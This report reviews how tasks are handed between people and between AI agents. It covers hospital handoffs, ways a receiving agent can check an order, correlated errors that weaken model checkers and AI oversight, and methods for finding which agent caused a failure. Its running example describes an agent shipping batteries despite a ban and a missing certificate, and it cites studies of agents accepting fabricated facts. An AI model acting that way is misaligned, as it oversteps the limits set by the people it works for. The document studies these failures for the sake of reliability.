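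The first person in each chain averaged 26.7 without the summary and 35.5 with it. Scores then fell by about 4 points per handoff, and the summary made no significant difference to that rate. It did prevent the worst failures. The lowest score with the summary was 12, while 28 per cent of scores without it were below 12, and a few people without it could answer almost nothing.

Schiavi and colleagues tested what people remembered, whereas a doctor on a real ward could have looked at the record again. This explains part of the contrast with the printed sheets. But the scores kept falling even though every sender in the second group had the summary during the handoff, so having the facts available evidently did not ensure that the next person took them in.

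### Senders who overestimate how well they were understood

Senders are poor judges of whether a handoff has worked. Chang, Arora and colleagues (2010), in *Interns overestimate the effectiveness of their hand-off communication*, interviewed junior doctors in Chicago who had just handed over their patients. They asked each sender to predict what the receiver would name as the most important information about each patient, and then asked the receiver. In 60 per cent of cases, the sender wrongly believed that the most important item had got across. The two doctors also disagreed about the reasons behind 60 per cent of the items. Both could consult the written handoff during the interviews, and both still rated the handoffs highly.

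Senders successfully communicated tasks 65 per cent of the time, advice about what might happen 69 per cent, and plain facts only 38 per cent. Chang and colleagues draw on a psychological theory that speakers judge a message from their own point of view. The sender knows why a fact matters, so the message seems clearer to them than it is.

Restating is meant to expose this gap, but few people do it unprompted. In a simulation in Geneva, Huber and colleagues gave 30 doctors a standard handoff of four patients. All of them asked questions, but only one restated what they had heard, and only for one patient. When the same doctors handed patients on, they included about half of what an expert panel considered essential. Senior doctors did no better than junior ones.

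Receivers can easily acknowledge a handoff instead of restating it. In *Critcomms*, a survey of Scottish ambulance clinicians who hand patients to specialist teams, 81 per cent said any acknowledgement was mostly a verbal "thank you". About half said receivers read the information back. Much like the A2A state "submitted", a "thank you" shows that the receiver got the message, but not that they understood it.

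Training led receivers to restate what they had heard more often at some hospitals but not at others. Restating became more common at all nine hospitals in the study by Starmer and colleagues, and the rate at the Sudanese hospital rose from 67 to 96 per cent. At the Brazilian children's hospital that Soares and colleagues studied, restating became less common after training, although the other parts of I-PASS held steady or became more common. The researchers believe doctors saw repeating what they had just heard as a waste of time.

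### Patients who move between institutions

Transfers between separate institutions are the closest match to a change of vendor. St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis shares the care of some children with cancer with affiliated clinics in other cities. The sites use separate record systems, and clinic staff could view St. Jude's records, but St. Jude's staff could not view the clinics' records. In one case, a clinic did not tell St. Jude when a patient would return, so nobody booked a scan. In another, St. Jude failed to pass on a message and a child's chemotherapy started late.

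Helmig, Cox and colleagues (2020), in *Handoff Communication between Remote Healthcare Facilities*, adapted I-PASS into an email with a summary of the plan, the medications, the actions needed and the date of the next visit. The receiver had to reply confirming that they understood the plan. Over seven months, staff sent the email and received a reply in 10 of 12 transfers. The researchers found no harm connected with the emails, but staff ratings of communication did not improve, and 12 transfers are far too few to show an effect on safety. They counted any reply that confirmed receipt, so it is unclear how many receivers understood the plan.

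*ISOBAR Implementation for Patient Handover* reports a larger effect on understanding, from a trial of another structured format for handovers from rescue services to a children's emergency department. Doctors' average score for remembering key information fifteen minutes after a handover rose from 7.60 before staff adopted the format to 8.85 at the end of the trial. Nurses also improved.

St. Jude and its clinics belong to one programme, which could agree on an email format and appoint someone at each site to promote it. This arrangement resembles federated governance, so it offers little evidence about open environments, where neither side can ask the other to adopt a format.

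### Where the 80 per cent comes from

Papers on handoffs often begin with the claim that poor communication causes 70 or 80 per cent of serious errors, though the claim varies from paper to paper.

| Where it appears | Share | Share of what | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starmer and colleagues | Two-thirds | Sentinel events | Miscommunication contributes |
| Soares and colleagues | Up to 70% | Causes of adverse events | Communication failure |
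| Helmig and colleagues | About 80% | Sentinel events | Communication failure contributes |
| Schiavi and colleagues | 80% | Medical errors | Communication failure and information loss, particularly in handoffs |
| Huber and colleagues, abstract | Up to 80% | Preventable medical errors | Miscommunication |
| Huber and colleagues, introduction | 80% | Serious medical errors | Ineffective handoffs |

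Several of these figures go back to the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals and collects reports of sentinel events, the most serious patient safety events, such as unexpected deaths. Hospitals submit most of these reports voluntarily, and an investigation usually finds several causes for each event. The data can support the claim that communication problems contributed to most of the reported events, but not that bad handoffs cause 80 per cent of errors, because handoffs are only one kind of communication and sentinel events are a small and unusual share of errors.

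The nine-hospital study also makes it hard to believe that handoffs cause four-fifths of all errors. If they did, medication errors, the most common type, should have clearly fallen when handoffs improved so much, but they didn't.

### How far the comparison with AI agents holds

Some causes of bad hospital handoffs, such as forgetting, fatigue and interruptions, do not apply to software. Before training, interruptions and unrelated talk took up 18 per cent of the handoff time that Soares and colleagues recorded. An agent can copy a message exactly at any hour, so it can have the benefit of the printed sheet with almost no effort. That benefit disappears if the agent writes a fresh summary at each step, or if the receiver's software later compacts the message. An exact copy also preserves any errors and omissions in the original. *Nursing handovers as resilient points of care* (2015), Drach-Zahavy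 and Hadid's study of 200 nursing handovers, found that documentation was missing from nearly half of the patients' files and that 23 per cent of cases had discrepancies in dosage.

Software can also enforce a structure in a way that a hospital can't. Kapuria's colleagues could stop filling in a form, but C's software can reject any order without an entry for contingencies. The entry may still be wrong or meaningless, as it was in many sessions that followed the I-PASS format.

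A bigger difference between hospital and agent handoffs is shared training, which lets two doctors keep a handoff short because each can fill in what the other leaves out. Even in hospitals this is less dependable than it sounds. The nurses interviewed for *Potential uses of AI for perioperative nursing handoffs* often received details they found irrelevant or unintelligible, and senders did not value the topics that receivers asked about. Agents that run on the same model share much general knowledge, but not what a particular supplier means by a delivery date or how its staff treat a missing certificate.

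Restating is the part of I-PASS that transfers least directly to AI agents. A language model can paraphrase almost any message well and still act on a different interpretation later. If C replies "400 packs, delivery by 12 March", B will agree, but the two agents will still be planning for different days. If C instead sends its plan, with the lorry leaving on 12 March and arriving on 15 March, B can see the mistake before C books anything.

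A restatement also exposes only the differences between two adjacent agents' versions of the instruction. If B has already turned 400 packs into 4,000, C will restate 4,000 and B will confirm it. A could catch this error only if C's restatement reached A. When C restates that it will ship now and send the certificate later, B can catch the error by comparing the reply with A's original instruction, but not by comparing it with B's own weakened message.

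Hospital staff who receive a handoff can also ask questions. The anaesthetists in the experiment by Schiavi and colleagues asked an average of 12 questions per handoff with the summary and 19 without it. In the experiments with coding agents, the receiver worked from a fixed record and could not question the sender. Those experiments may underestimate how well agents could do if they talked to each other, provided the receiver noticed what it needed to ask.

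The medical definition of a handoff includes a transfer of accountability, which has no direct counterpart between AI agents. A nurse who accepts a patient has a professional duty and can lose the right to practise, but an agent faces no comparable penalty. Its acceptance of a task therefore matters only as far as it binds the company behind it.

Nobody appears to have published a trial of the full I-PASS sequence between AI agents, in which the receiver restates the task and the sender corrects it. Researchers have tested parts of the sender's role, such as the notes with fixed fields that KC and Budathoki gave to coding agents and the four-part conditions that Sun and colleagues restored to damaged handoffs. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) describes software that combines a computer's activity log with a worker's own notes,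 records where each fact came from, marks contradictions and has a language model write the handover report. In 13 test cases, the combined reports preserved more useful information than either source alone and contained much less misinformation than reports that a model wrote directly from the same two sources. However, the senders were people, and Bishop and colleagues estimated the reports' usefulness without having a person or agent take over the task.

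## How a receiving agent can check the work it is given

Restating a task exposes the receiver's misunderstandings, but the receiver also needs a way to catch the sender's mistakes, such as B's order for 4,000 battery packs instead of 400.

Verification means comparing a claim with evidence that would probably look different if the claim were false. C can verify the quantity by comparing B's order with the manufacturer's original instruction or spending limit.

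Format validation is a weaker test because it confirms only that a quantity is a whole number and that a date has the right form, so a mistaken 4,000 passes as easily as the correct 400. The sender's stated confidence also adds little, because it comes from the same process that produced the mistake.

Agreement between agents is better evidence, but much weaker than it would be if their errors were independent. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven families judge whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9 per cent of the time, whereas nine equally accurate but independent judges would have been right about 99.99 per cent of the time.

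### How readily agents accept wrong input

Agents often have the evidence to reject a mistake but don't use it. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traced the origin of the error in 95 failed runs. In 90 per cent of the runs by Magentic-One, a team of agents from Microsoft, the record contained evidence against the error, but no agent used it. Other agents usually accepted a fabricated fact and reported it within a few turns. Because all these runs failed, the figures don't show how often agents accept false input in general.

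Models acting as judges also accept many wrong answers. In one example from *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025), Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B marked 71 per cent of a smaller Qwen model's written answers as correct, though the smaller model had got only 41 per cent right when given multiple-choice options.

In *Preventing Error Propagation in Multi-Agent AI through Runtime Monitoring* (June 2026), Sakib and Das counted both the errors that a second opinion fixed and those it caused. Microsoft's Phi-3 and Google's Gemma-2 each answered multiple-choice questions alone, read the other's reasoning and answered again.

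| Subject | Model revising its answer | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Phi-3 | 20 of 23 | 1 of 35 |
| Cybersecurity | Gemma-2 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 51 |
| Machine learning | Phi-3 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 104 |
| Machine learning | Gemma-2 | 4 of 5 | 2 of 105 |
| Networking | Phi-3 | 11 of 16 | 3 of 82 |
| Networking | Gemma-2 | 5 of 9 | 6 of 89 |

Overall, the models corrected 51 of 66 wrong answers and made 16 of 466 right ones wrong. The exchange helped most when the model revising its answer was weak to begin with. On networking questions, Gemma-2 did slightly worse after reading Phi-3's reasoning. Meta's Llama 3.2 then judged the revised answers and scored 88.8 per cent, below the 90.8 per cent that Gemma-2 had scored alone.

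These models came from three developers, but each had the original question and its own answer to compare with the other's. An agent that receives only a finished order has neither, so it would probably fix fewer errors.

Sakib and Das also propose a way to monitor such exchanges as they happen. Software would measure how similar two agents' reasoning is and treat a large difference as a warning. It would then score each possible answer by how strongly both lines of reasoning support it, minus a penalty for unresolved conflict. They report the accuracy of the revised answers, but not how well the warning identifies wrong answers. The method would miss a mistake that both agents make for the same reason. It also needs the sender's reasoning, which another company will usually keep private.

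### Five ways to check an order

C can check B's order in several ways, which differ in cost and in the mistakes they catch.

| Method | What C might do | Main cost | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the sender | Ask B whether 12 March is the shipping or the arrival date | A short delay | Missing or ambiguous details | Mistakes that B hasn't noticed |
| Check the source | Compare the order with the manufacturer's instruction | Getting access to a document that may be confidential | Anything B changed or left out | Mistakes in the instruction itself |
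| Redo part of the work | Calculate the journey time again | More computing, in proportion to the work repeated | Slips in reasoning or arithmetic | Wrong inputs that both attempts use |
| Consult another model | Have a second model review the order | Another model call, and showing the order to another vendor | Mistakes the second model can recognise | Blind spots that both models share |
| Refuse | Decline to ship until the certificate is on file | Delay, and perhaps a lost sale | Missing approvals and documents | Plausible errors that break no rule |

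The most detailed evidence on asking questions comes from AgentAsk, a module that decides when a message between agents needs one. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025) first examined 824 logs of agents working together and sorted the message errors into four types. Signal corruption, where a wrong intermediate result is treated as fact, made up 36.8 per cent. Data gaps, where the message omits something important, made up 29.1 per cent. Referential drift, where agents use the same term for different things, made up 27.3 per cent. Capability gaps, where an agent receives work it isn't suited to, made up the remaining 6.8 per cent. In the battery order, the wrong quantity is signal corruption, the missing certificate condition is a data gap and the two meanings of the delivery date are referential drift.

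AgentAsk reads each message and chooses whether to ask a question, which agent to ask and what to ask it. Lin and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to copy a stronger model's choices, then improved it by reinforcement learning. This training rewarded the model when one question settled the matter and when the final answer was correct, and penalized it when it had to ask again.

AgentAsk raised average accuracy by 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points when it was added to four existing multi-agent systems and tested on mathematics, general knowledge and programming. When OpenAI's much larger GPT-5 asked the questions instead, the gain was 4.4 to 4.7 points. The "up to 4.69%" in the paper's abstract matches GPT-5's best average, not AgentAsk's. But the small module was faster and much cheaper. In one comparison on school mathematics problems, it added 8 per cent to the running time and 4.9 per cent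 to the cost, while GPT-5 added 29 and 34 per cent.

A single question settled 82.5 per cent of data gaps and 75.4 per cent of corrupted signals, but only 58.3 per cent of referential drift and 49.5 per cent of capability gaps. A problem counted as settled when the module did not call for another question, even if the answer was wrong. B could, for example, confirm its own wrong quantity. The working agents all ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so no task passed between different vendors' models.

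Checking the source can catch the wrong quantity even if B is certain of it. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), this can work when the checker runs on the same model as the worker because the checker can concentrate on one claim and look up evidence the worker never used. A mistake can still get through if nobody checks the claim that contains it.

A fresh source of evidence may matter more than a different model. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026), a paper on AI code review, cites a September 2026 experiment with 2,880 scenarios and a fixed number of model calls. When different models voted on the same evidence, they approved 62.9 per cent of risky proposals. With independent sources, approvals fell to 22.9 per cent. This suggests that, for the battery order, C would learn more from reading the manufacturer's instruction than from getting several opinions on B's message.

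One advantage of refusal is that C does not need to know the right answer. In the office simulation by Sun and colleagues, executors that had to find visible authorisation before acting almost never took the forbidden action, even though most of their handoffs were still damaged. A similar rule would stop C from shipping without a certificate, but it would not restrict the quantity unless C also had an order limit.

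### Repeating the work and taking a vote

*The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name from the company Lyzr. It divides a job into small actions and runs each one five times on a mixture of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models. Software groups the answers by meaning and picks one from the largest group. If too few runs agree, the system adds more, up to 13.

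The scheme's reliability depends on the runs making independent errors. If each of n runs is wrong with probability p, the probability that at least half are wrong is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = n/2 (rounded up) to n.

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. With five runs that are each wrong 5 per cent of the time, P is 0.116 per cent. With 13 runs, P falls to about one in a million. Patel and colleagues report 3.4 errors per million actions for the full system, which is named after the manufacturing standard with the same error rate.

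The paper's own analysis of correlated errors casts doubt on that number. If errors have correlation ρ, the bound on the error rate becomes (1 − ρ)P + ρp. Patel and colleagues report a correlation of about 0.08 between models from different families. At that value, the second term alone is 0.4 per cent, or 4,000 errors per million. They calculate that the scheme could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but this appears to be an algebra mistake. With 13 runs, their formula gives a bound below 3.4 errors per million only if the correlation is under about 0.00005.

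Voting could still be worthwhile. Even with a correlation of 0.08, the formula gives an error rate of about 0.5 per cent for five runs, a tenth of the rate for one run. But repetition helps only with mistakes that vary from run to run. If C's software reads the same order 13 times, every run will start from 4,000 packs. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that voting cannot correct an error that all the agents share.

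Other measurements found much higher correlations. The average among Kohli's nine judges was 0.391. A panel of k judges with average correlation ρ provides as much information as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes, which is about 2.2 votes for these nine judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 2.6.

A majority vote can also be less accurate than the best model taking part. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions. But the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average, so the wrong answer often won the vote.

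### Whether a checker from another vendor is safer

The argument for using another vendor's model as a checker is that companies train their models differently, so the models should make different mistakes. The benefit depends on how often the checker misses the errors the worker makes.

Suppose a worker gets 10 per cent of orders wrong, and a checker misses 20 per cent of those errors. If someone fixes every error the checker finds, 2 per cent of orders remain wrong. If the checker shares the worker's blind spots and misses 60 per cent of the errors instead, 6 per cent of orders remain wrong.

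Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula that connects these numbers to correlation. If two models are wrong with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, both are wrong with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

In the example, the worker gets 10% of orders wrong (p₁ = 0.10), and the checker would misjudge 20% of all orders (p₂ = 0.20). A correlation of one third between their errors triples the errors that remain after checking, compared with uncorrelated errors.

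| Correlation between errors | Worker's errors that the checker misses | Orders still wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 2.0% |
| 0.26 | 51% | 5.1% |
| 0.33 | 60% | 6.0% |
| 0.36 | 63% | 6.3% |
| 0.67, the highest possible here | 100% | 10.0% |

Gorbett and colleagues measured the values 0.26 and 0.36 by having pairs of models, drawn from 15 open models in five families, judge the same true and false claims. They inferred the judgements using probes, small classifiers that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a claim as true. The average correlation was 0.36 for models in the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. In the battery example, replacing a same-family checker with one from another family would therefore reduce the remaining errors from 6.3 to 5.1 per cent.

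The benefit of pairing models from different families was even smaller in their own data. Two models from the same family both accepted a false claim 9.8 per cent of the time, compared with 8.9 per cent for models from different families. With another type of probe, pairs from different families did slightly worse, at 8.9 per cent against 8.4 per cent for pairs from the same family. The rate for individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

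Larger surveys also found that models from different companies share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time for random choices. After adjusting for accuracy, two models from the same company agreed only about two percentage points more often. The 60 per cent figure covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it does not measure how often a checker would miss an error.

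The errors of more accurate models were more alike, even when the models came from different companies. Goel and colleagues found the same pattern in 130 models, using a measure that adjusts for the agreement expected from accuracy alone. They also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy.

Newer models still share some failures. Josef Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, or 5.2 per cent. A statistical model based on the correlation between each pair had predicted 2.3 per cent. In a smaller group of 15 models, the average correlation on a mixture of tasks was 0.53 between models in the same family and 0.46 between models in different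 families. On a harder test, the averages were 0.40 and 0.38.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) provides the best direct evidence in favour of a second vendor. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions found 42.7 per cent of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by another company's model found 56.7 per cent. But two reviews by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair, so the improvement may reflect GPT-5.4's ability rather than the difference between vendors. Google's small Gemini 2.5 Flash was no better a reviewer than Claude. Even the mixed pair missed 43 per cent of the errors, more than twice the miss rate of the good checker in the battery example.

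Pairing models that differ in caution may help more than pairing models from different vendors. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma auditor shared at least as many errors with a Qwen judge as another Qwen model did. The largest gain, 10 percentage points, came from combining a model that was reluctant to give a verdict with a more decisive one. Only six combinations were available, so this pattern needs further testing.

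A deployer can measure differences between models without access to their internals. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, collected answers from 38 models to open-ended questions and tested how well each pair of answers compressed together. Answers with a similar structure compress into a smaller file when combined. This measure, adjusted for length and the characters used, helped predict which models would share wrong answers on unrelated tests. Groups of five models chosen for their differences gave about 10% fewer wrong majority votes than equally capable groups. They have not yet tested the method on agents that use tools.

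Contradictory answers are another warning sign. Gorbett and colleagues asked models to judge opposite claims separately, for example that 61 is below 72 and that it is above 72. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one, so the test can reveal an error without an answer key. C could ask its checker separately whether B's date is the day the packs leave and whether it is the day they arrive. If the checker accepts both, C should ask B. The test won't reveal an error if the checker consistently accepts only the wrong meaning.

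If B's message is all that a checker has to go on, no choice of model will reveal the wrong quantity.

### Two vendors with the same model

Agents from different vendors may also run on the same model. Most of the prominent agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed run on one of three model families, and vendors don't always disclose which. A procurement firm could buy a sourcing agent from one company and a checking agent from another without learning that both use the same model.

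Kim, Garg and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. These made up about 22 per cent of all the questions, so the match is very unlikely to be chance. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models. The result doesn't prove that they were the same model, but anyone using one to check the other would have gained almost nothing.

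A buyer can run the same test by giving both agents difficult questions with known answers and comparing their mistakes. The result may become outdated, because a vendor can change the underlying model without renaming the product. Different answers also don't prove that the models differ, since two vendors can give the same model different instructions and tools.

### When a check is worth its cost

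Checking every message could cost more than the errors it prevents. In the battery example, a checker that misses 60 per cent of errors catches four errors in every 100 orders. If each check costs $1, catching one error costs $25, which is poor value if the error is in a draft that someone can fix in a minute. If the checker also wrongly stops 5 per cent of the correct orders, it raises 4.5 false alarms for every four errors it catches, and someone has to deal with each of them.

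Extra checks can also make results worse, as happened when Gemma-2 revised its answers on networking. When Lin and colleagues removed AgentAsk's penalty for repeated questions, accuracy on a programming test fell from 83.6 to 81.3 per cent, and the running time it added rose from 3 to 18 per cent.

One response is to check only the messages most likely to be wrong. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a method for estimating how much risk a receiver inherits from earlier agents. It learns separately how correct and incorrect senders affect the receiver, then carries the estimated risk forward through the chain. In sequential systems, tracking risk over several steps improved how well the method ranked outputs by risk. Its score rose by 0.03 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The method relies on records of what the agents did, which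 separate companies rarely share.

The other response is to put checks before irreversible actions. Agent C can leave small doubts unresolved while it drafts a delivery plan, then compare the quantity, date and certificate with the manufacturer's instruction before it commits to anything. The same $1 check is cheap if it stops 3,600 unwanted packs from leaving the warehouse. This seems to be the better general rule, although nobody appears to have tested it against checking at every step.

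The rule saves less checking between companies than within one. Inside a company, many handoffs only move a draft from one agent to another. In the battery order, B commits the manufacturer's money, C sets stock aside and D sends a lorry, so almost every handoff comes just before an action that is hard to undo. A check just before shipping would also come too late to prevent a dispute between B and C over the order. C therefore needs to check the quantity before it accepts the order, and the certificate again before the packs leave.

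## Finding the agent and the step that caused a failure

Suppose the checks fail, and inspectors seize the battery packs from a lorry because they have no transport safety certificate. In this version of the order, B had changed the ban on shipping to "certificate to follow". C searched the supplier's files, found no certificate and booked the lorry anyway. The freight company had told D to check the papers before collecting batteries, but D didn't.

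Failure attribution means identifying the agent and the step that caused a failure. The seizure is what *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the final failure symptom, the point where the failure becomes visible. To attribute the failure, an investigator looks for the earlier action that would have changed the result if it had been different. Blame is a separate matter because it also depends on what each company owed the others and could have known. For example, D's collection of the packs would have contributed to the seizure even if nobody had told D about certificates.

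### Three definitions, three verdicts

Much of this research builds on Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs by teams of agents, each labelled with one decisive error. *StepFinder* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents the benchmark's definition of a decisive error as a test. An action is a candidate if the task succeeds when that action is replaced with a correct one, everything before it stays the same, and the run continues from there. The earliest candidate is the decisive error.

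In the battery order, the first candidate for the decisive error is B's message to C. Restoring the full condition prevented every forbidden action in the simulation by Sun and colleagues, so a message that included the ban might well have prevented the seizure. But if C would have shipped the packs whatever B wrote, the decisive error is C's. The answer also depends on what counts as success. If C had followed the full condition, it would have kept the packs in the warehouse and avoided the seizure, but the factory would still have had no batteries on 12 March unless somebody obtained the certificate in time.

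*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the decisive step as the earliest point at which failure becomes inevitable. A mistake still counts as recoverable while a later agent has the explicit job of catching it. In the paper's example, one agent invents a fact and a verifier two steps later fails to notice, so the verifier's step is the decisive one. This rule attributes the battery failure to D. If the freight company had never given D the job of checking, the rule would attribute the failure to C, even though D would have behaved the same way. The definition therefore depends on both what caused the failure and what each agent was assigned to do, so applying it to the battery order requires knowing what instructions the freight company gave D.

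*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) rejects the premise that each failure has one right answer. Three experts marked every step that they thought helped cause the failure in 289 runs, and gave a reason and a better action for each. All three agreed on only 16.2 per cent of the marked steps, and 56.1 per cent were marked by just one. Some disagreements come from different ideas of a sensible plan. For example, one expert may fault an agent for writing code before searching the web, while another finds that acceptable. The resulting benchmark, MP-Bench, keeps every marked step and ranks the steps by how many experts chose them. For the battery order, such a list would probably include B, C and D. C might come first, since it is hard to think of a sensible plan that includes shipping batteries after finding that the certificate is missing.

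### What automated methods can find

Researchers usually report two scores. Agent accuracy is the share of failures in which a method identifies the right agent, and step accuracy is the share in which it identifies the right step. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) notes that agent accuracy is the coarser measure, because an agent may act many times in one run and a method can identify the right agent but the wrong step.

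Chen and colleagues collected 220 failures from three systems, one of them a single agent whose parts they treated separately. They recorded what each agent received as well as what it wrote, and their best method without re-runs used a coding agent to search these records. Zhu and colleagues' StepFinder is a small network that scores every step of a run. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained another small network that models steps and agents together. They trained it on TracerTraj, whose labels came from re-runs with corrections and from planted faults, as *AgenTracer* describes.

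| Method | Failures tested | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model reading the whole record, 2025 | Who&When | 51–54% | 13–14% |
| Chen and colleagues, outputs only | Their own 220 | 54% | 17% |
| Chen and colleagues, full traces | Their own 220 | 66% | 30% |
| Chen and colleagues, full traces and re-runs | Their own 220 | 67% | 33% |
| StepFinder | Who&When, shorter runs | Not reported | 30% |
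| StepFinder | Who&When, longer runs | Not reported | 23% |
| ASCon | TracerTraj | 81% | 63% |
| ASCon without retraining | Who&When | 46% | 20% |

Most of the benefit of full traces comes from the agents' inputs. When Chen and colleagues removed only the inputs, agent accuracy fell to 56 per cent and step accuracy to 19 per cent. They also judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21 per cent of the failures in Who&When, because that benchmark contains only what agents wrote. In the battery order, C's request for a lorry looks the same whether C never received the ban, which would be B's mistake, or received it and ignored it, which would be C's. Developers need C's input to tell which happened.

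When Jiang and colleagues tested ASCon and StepFinder on unfamiliar systems, both tools' scores fell sharply. A company that trains such a tool on its own agents therefore can't assume that it will work on a supplier's agents. ASCon's predictions were still useful as hints for a language model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified the right step in 22 per cent of the Who&When failures without them and 43 per cent with them.

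A method can also score well because of where errors tend to fall in a benchmark. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that always choosing the last step gave the correct answer 88 and 96 per cent of the time on two sets of customer-service failures. That rule would do badly on long runs that fail because of an early error. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), the median distance from the root error to the end of the run ranged from 24 to 186 steps, depending on the source of the tasks.

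Early errors are harder to find than late ones in at least some systems. In runs by Microsoft's Magentic-One, Chen and colleagues found the right step for 8 per cent of failures that began in the first third of a run and for 52 per cent of those that began in the last third. They attribute this to poor plans and badly assigned subtasks, which may cause no visible trouble until later work fails. B's softened condition is this kind of error, because it causes no visible trouble until the inspectors stop the lorry.

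*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, November 2026) presents a method for tracing such errors back through the handoffs. The method starts from the final result and selects earlier steps linked to it by a handoff or by recurring details such as numbers and identifiers. A language model then reads those steps closely, along with a brief overview of the whole run. Across two benchmarks and two models, the method identified the faulty step about 2 to 3 percentage points more often than the most accurate rival, while processing 66 to 90 per cent less text. In the battery order, "400" and "12 March" would help link the messages. The certificate condition would not help once it had disappeared from them, so the method would depend on the handoffs to lead back to B.

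In and colleagues argue that single-answer benchmarks make models look worse than they are, because they mark defensible answers as wrong. On MP-Bench, a score of 1 means a model ranked the steps as the experts did. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on runs by a hand-designed system, compared with 0.13 for random ranking. On shorter runs by automatically assembled teams, it scored 0.79, compared with 0.31 for random ranking. The objection to the marking is fair, but the experts also worked from finished records, so matching them shows only that a model reads a record much as an expert would.

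### Re-running the chain with one step changed

The record of the battery order shows that a condition was softened and the packs were later seized, but it can't show whether inspectors would have seized them anyway. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that anyone who attributes a failure to something in an agent's history should support the claim with an experiment. For the battery order, that means restoring the chain to the moment C reads B's message, replacing only the message, and letting the agents continue. If C then ships without a certificate less often, the wording of the message was a cause.

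*Who&When Pro* (2026) starts with a successful run, replays the first part exactly, then adds one error. According to *ReCast* (2026), the pipeline keeps only the cases in which the added error turned success into failure. This produced 12,326 failures with a known cause, although planted errors may not resemble the ones agents make on their own.

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, tested natural failures. They resumed a coding agent, running on Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B, from many points in 47 of its failed runs. Let V(t) be the probability that the agent succeeds if it continues from the situation after step t. The loss at step t, and that step's share of the failure, are

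Δ(t) = V(t − 1) − V(t) and ρ(t) = Δ(t)/V(0).

V ends at zero in a failed run, so the shares add up to 1. Suppose the battery order starts with a 90 per cent chance of avoiding seizure, which falls to 60 per cent after B's message, 20 per cent after C books the lorry and zero after D skips the check. The shares are then about 33 per cent for B, 44 per cent for C and 22 per cent for D. C's booking is the largest cause, though the first definition pointed to B and the second to D.

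This measure compares a step with what the agent usually does, whereas the Who&When definition compares it with a correct action. If B softened every condition it handled, the order would have had a poor chance of success from the start, and B's message would reduce that chance only slightly. B could still be the responsible agent under the Who&When definition, so a step with no measured loss may still contain a mistake.

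With that caveat, Shen and colleagues' results suggest that reading the record is an unreliable way to find the step that caused a failure. Four OpenAI models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, read the 47 failed runs and named the first mistake in each. Only 7 of their 188 answers matched the step with the largest loss. That figure is somewhat uncertain, because the researchers used extra runs to confirm the position of the largest loss in only 13 cases. They measured the loss at the steps the models named more directly, and 64 of the 95 steps they tested had none. A human annotator did only a little better, with no loss at 5 of 10 tested steps. GPT-6.1 Sol also found mistakes in 8 of 10 runs that had succeeded. Many failures may not have a single decisive step, since about two-thirds of the models' answers were for runs where no one step accounted for half of the total loss.

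Such experiments need many re-runs because the agents' behaviour is partly random. Suppose C ships without a certificate 60 per cent of the time after the softened message and 20 per cent of the time after the full one. A single re-run with the full message in which C holds the packs proves little, because C would have held them 40 per cent of the time even after the softened message. Shen and colleagues needed an average of 331 continuations for each failed run. They could reconstruct only 70 of the 94 runs they tried, because the others printed values that changed each time.

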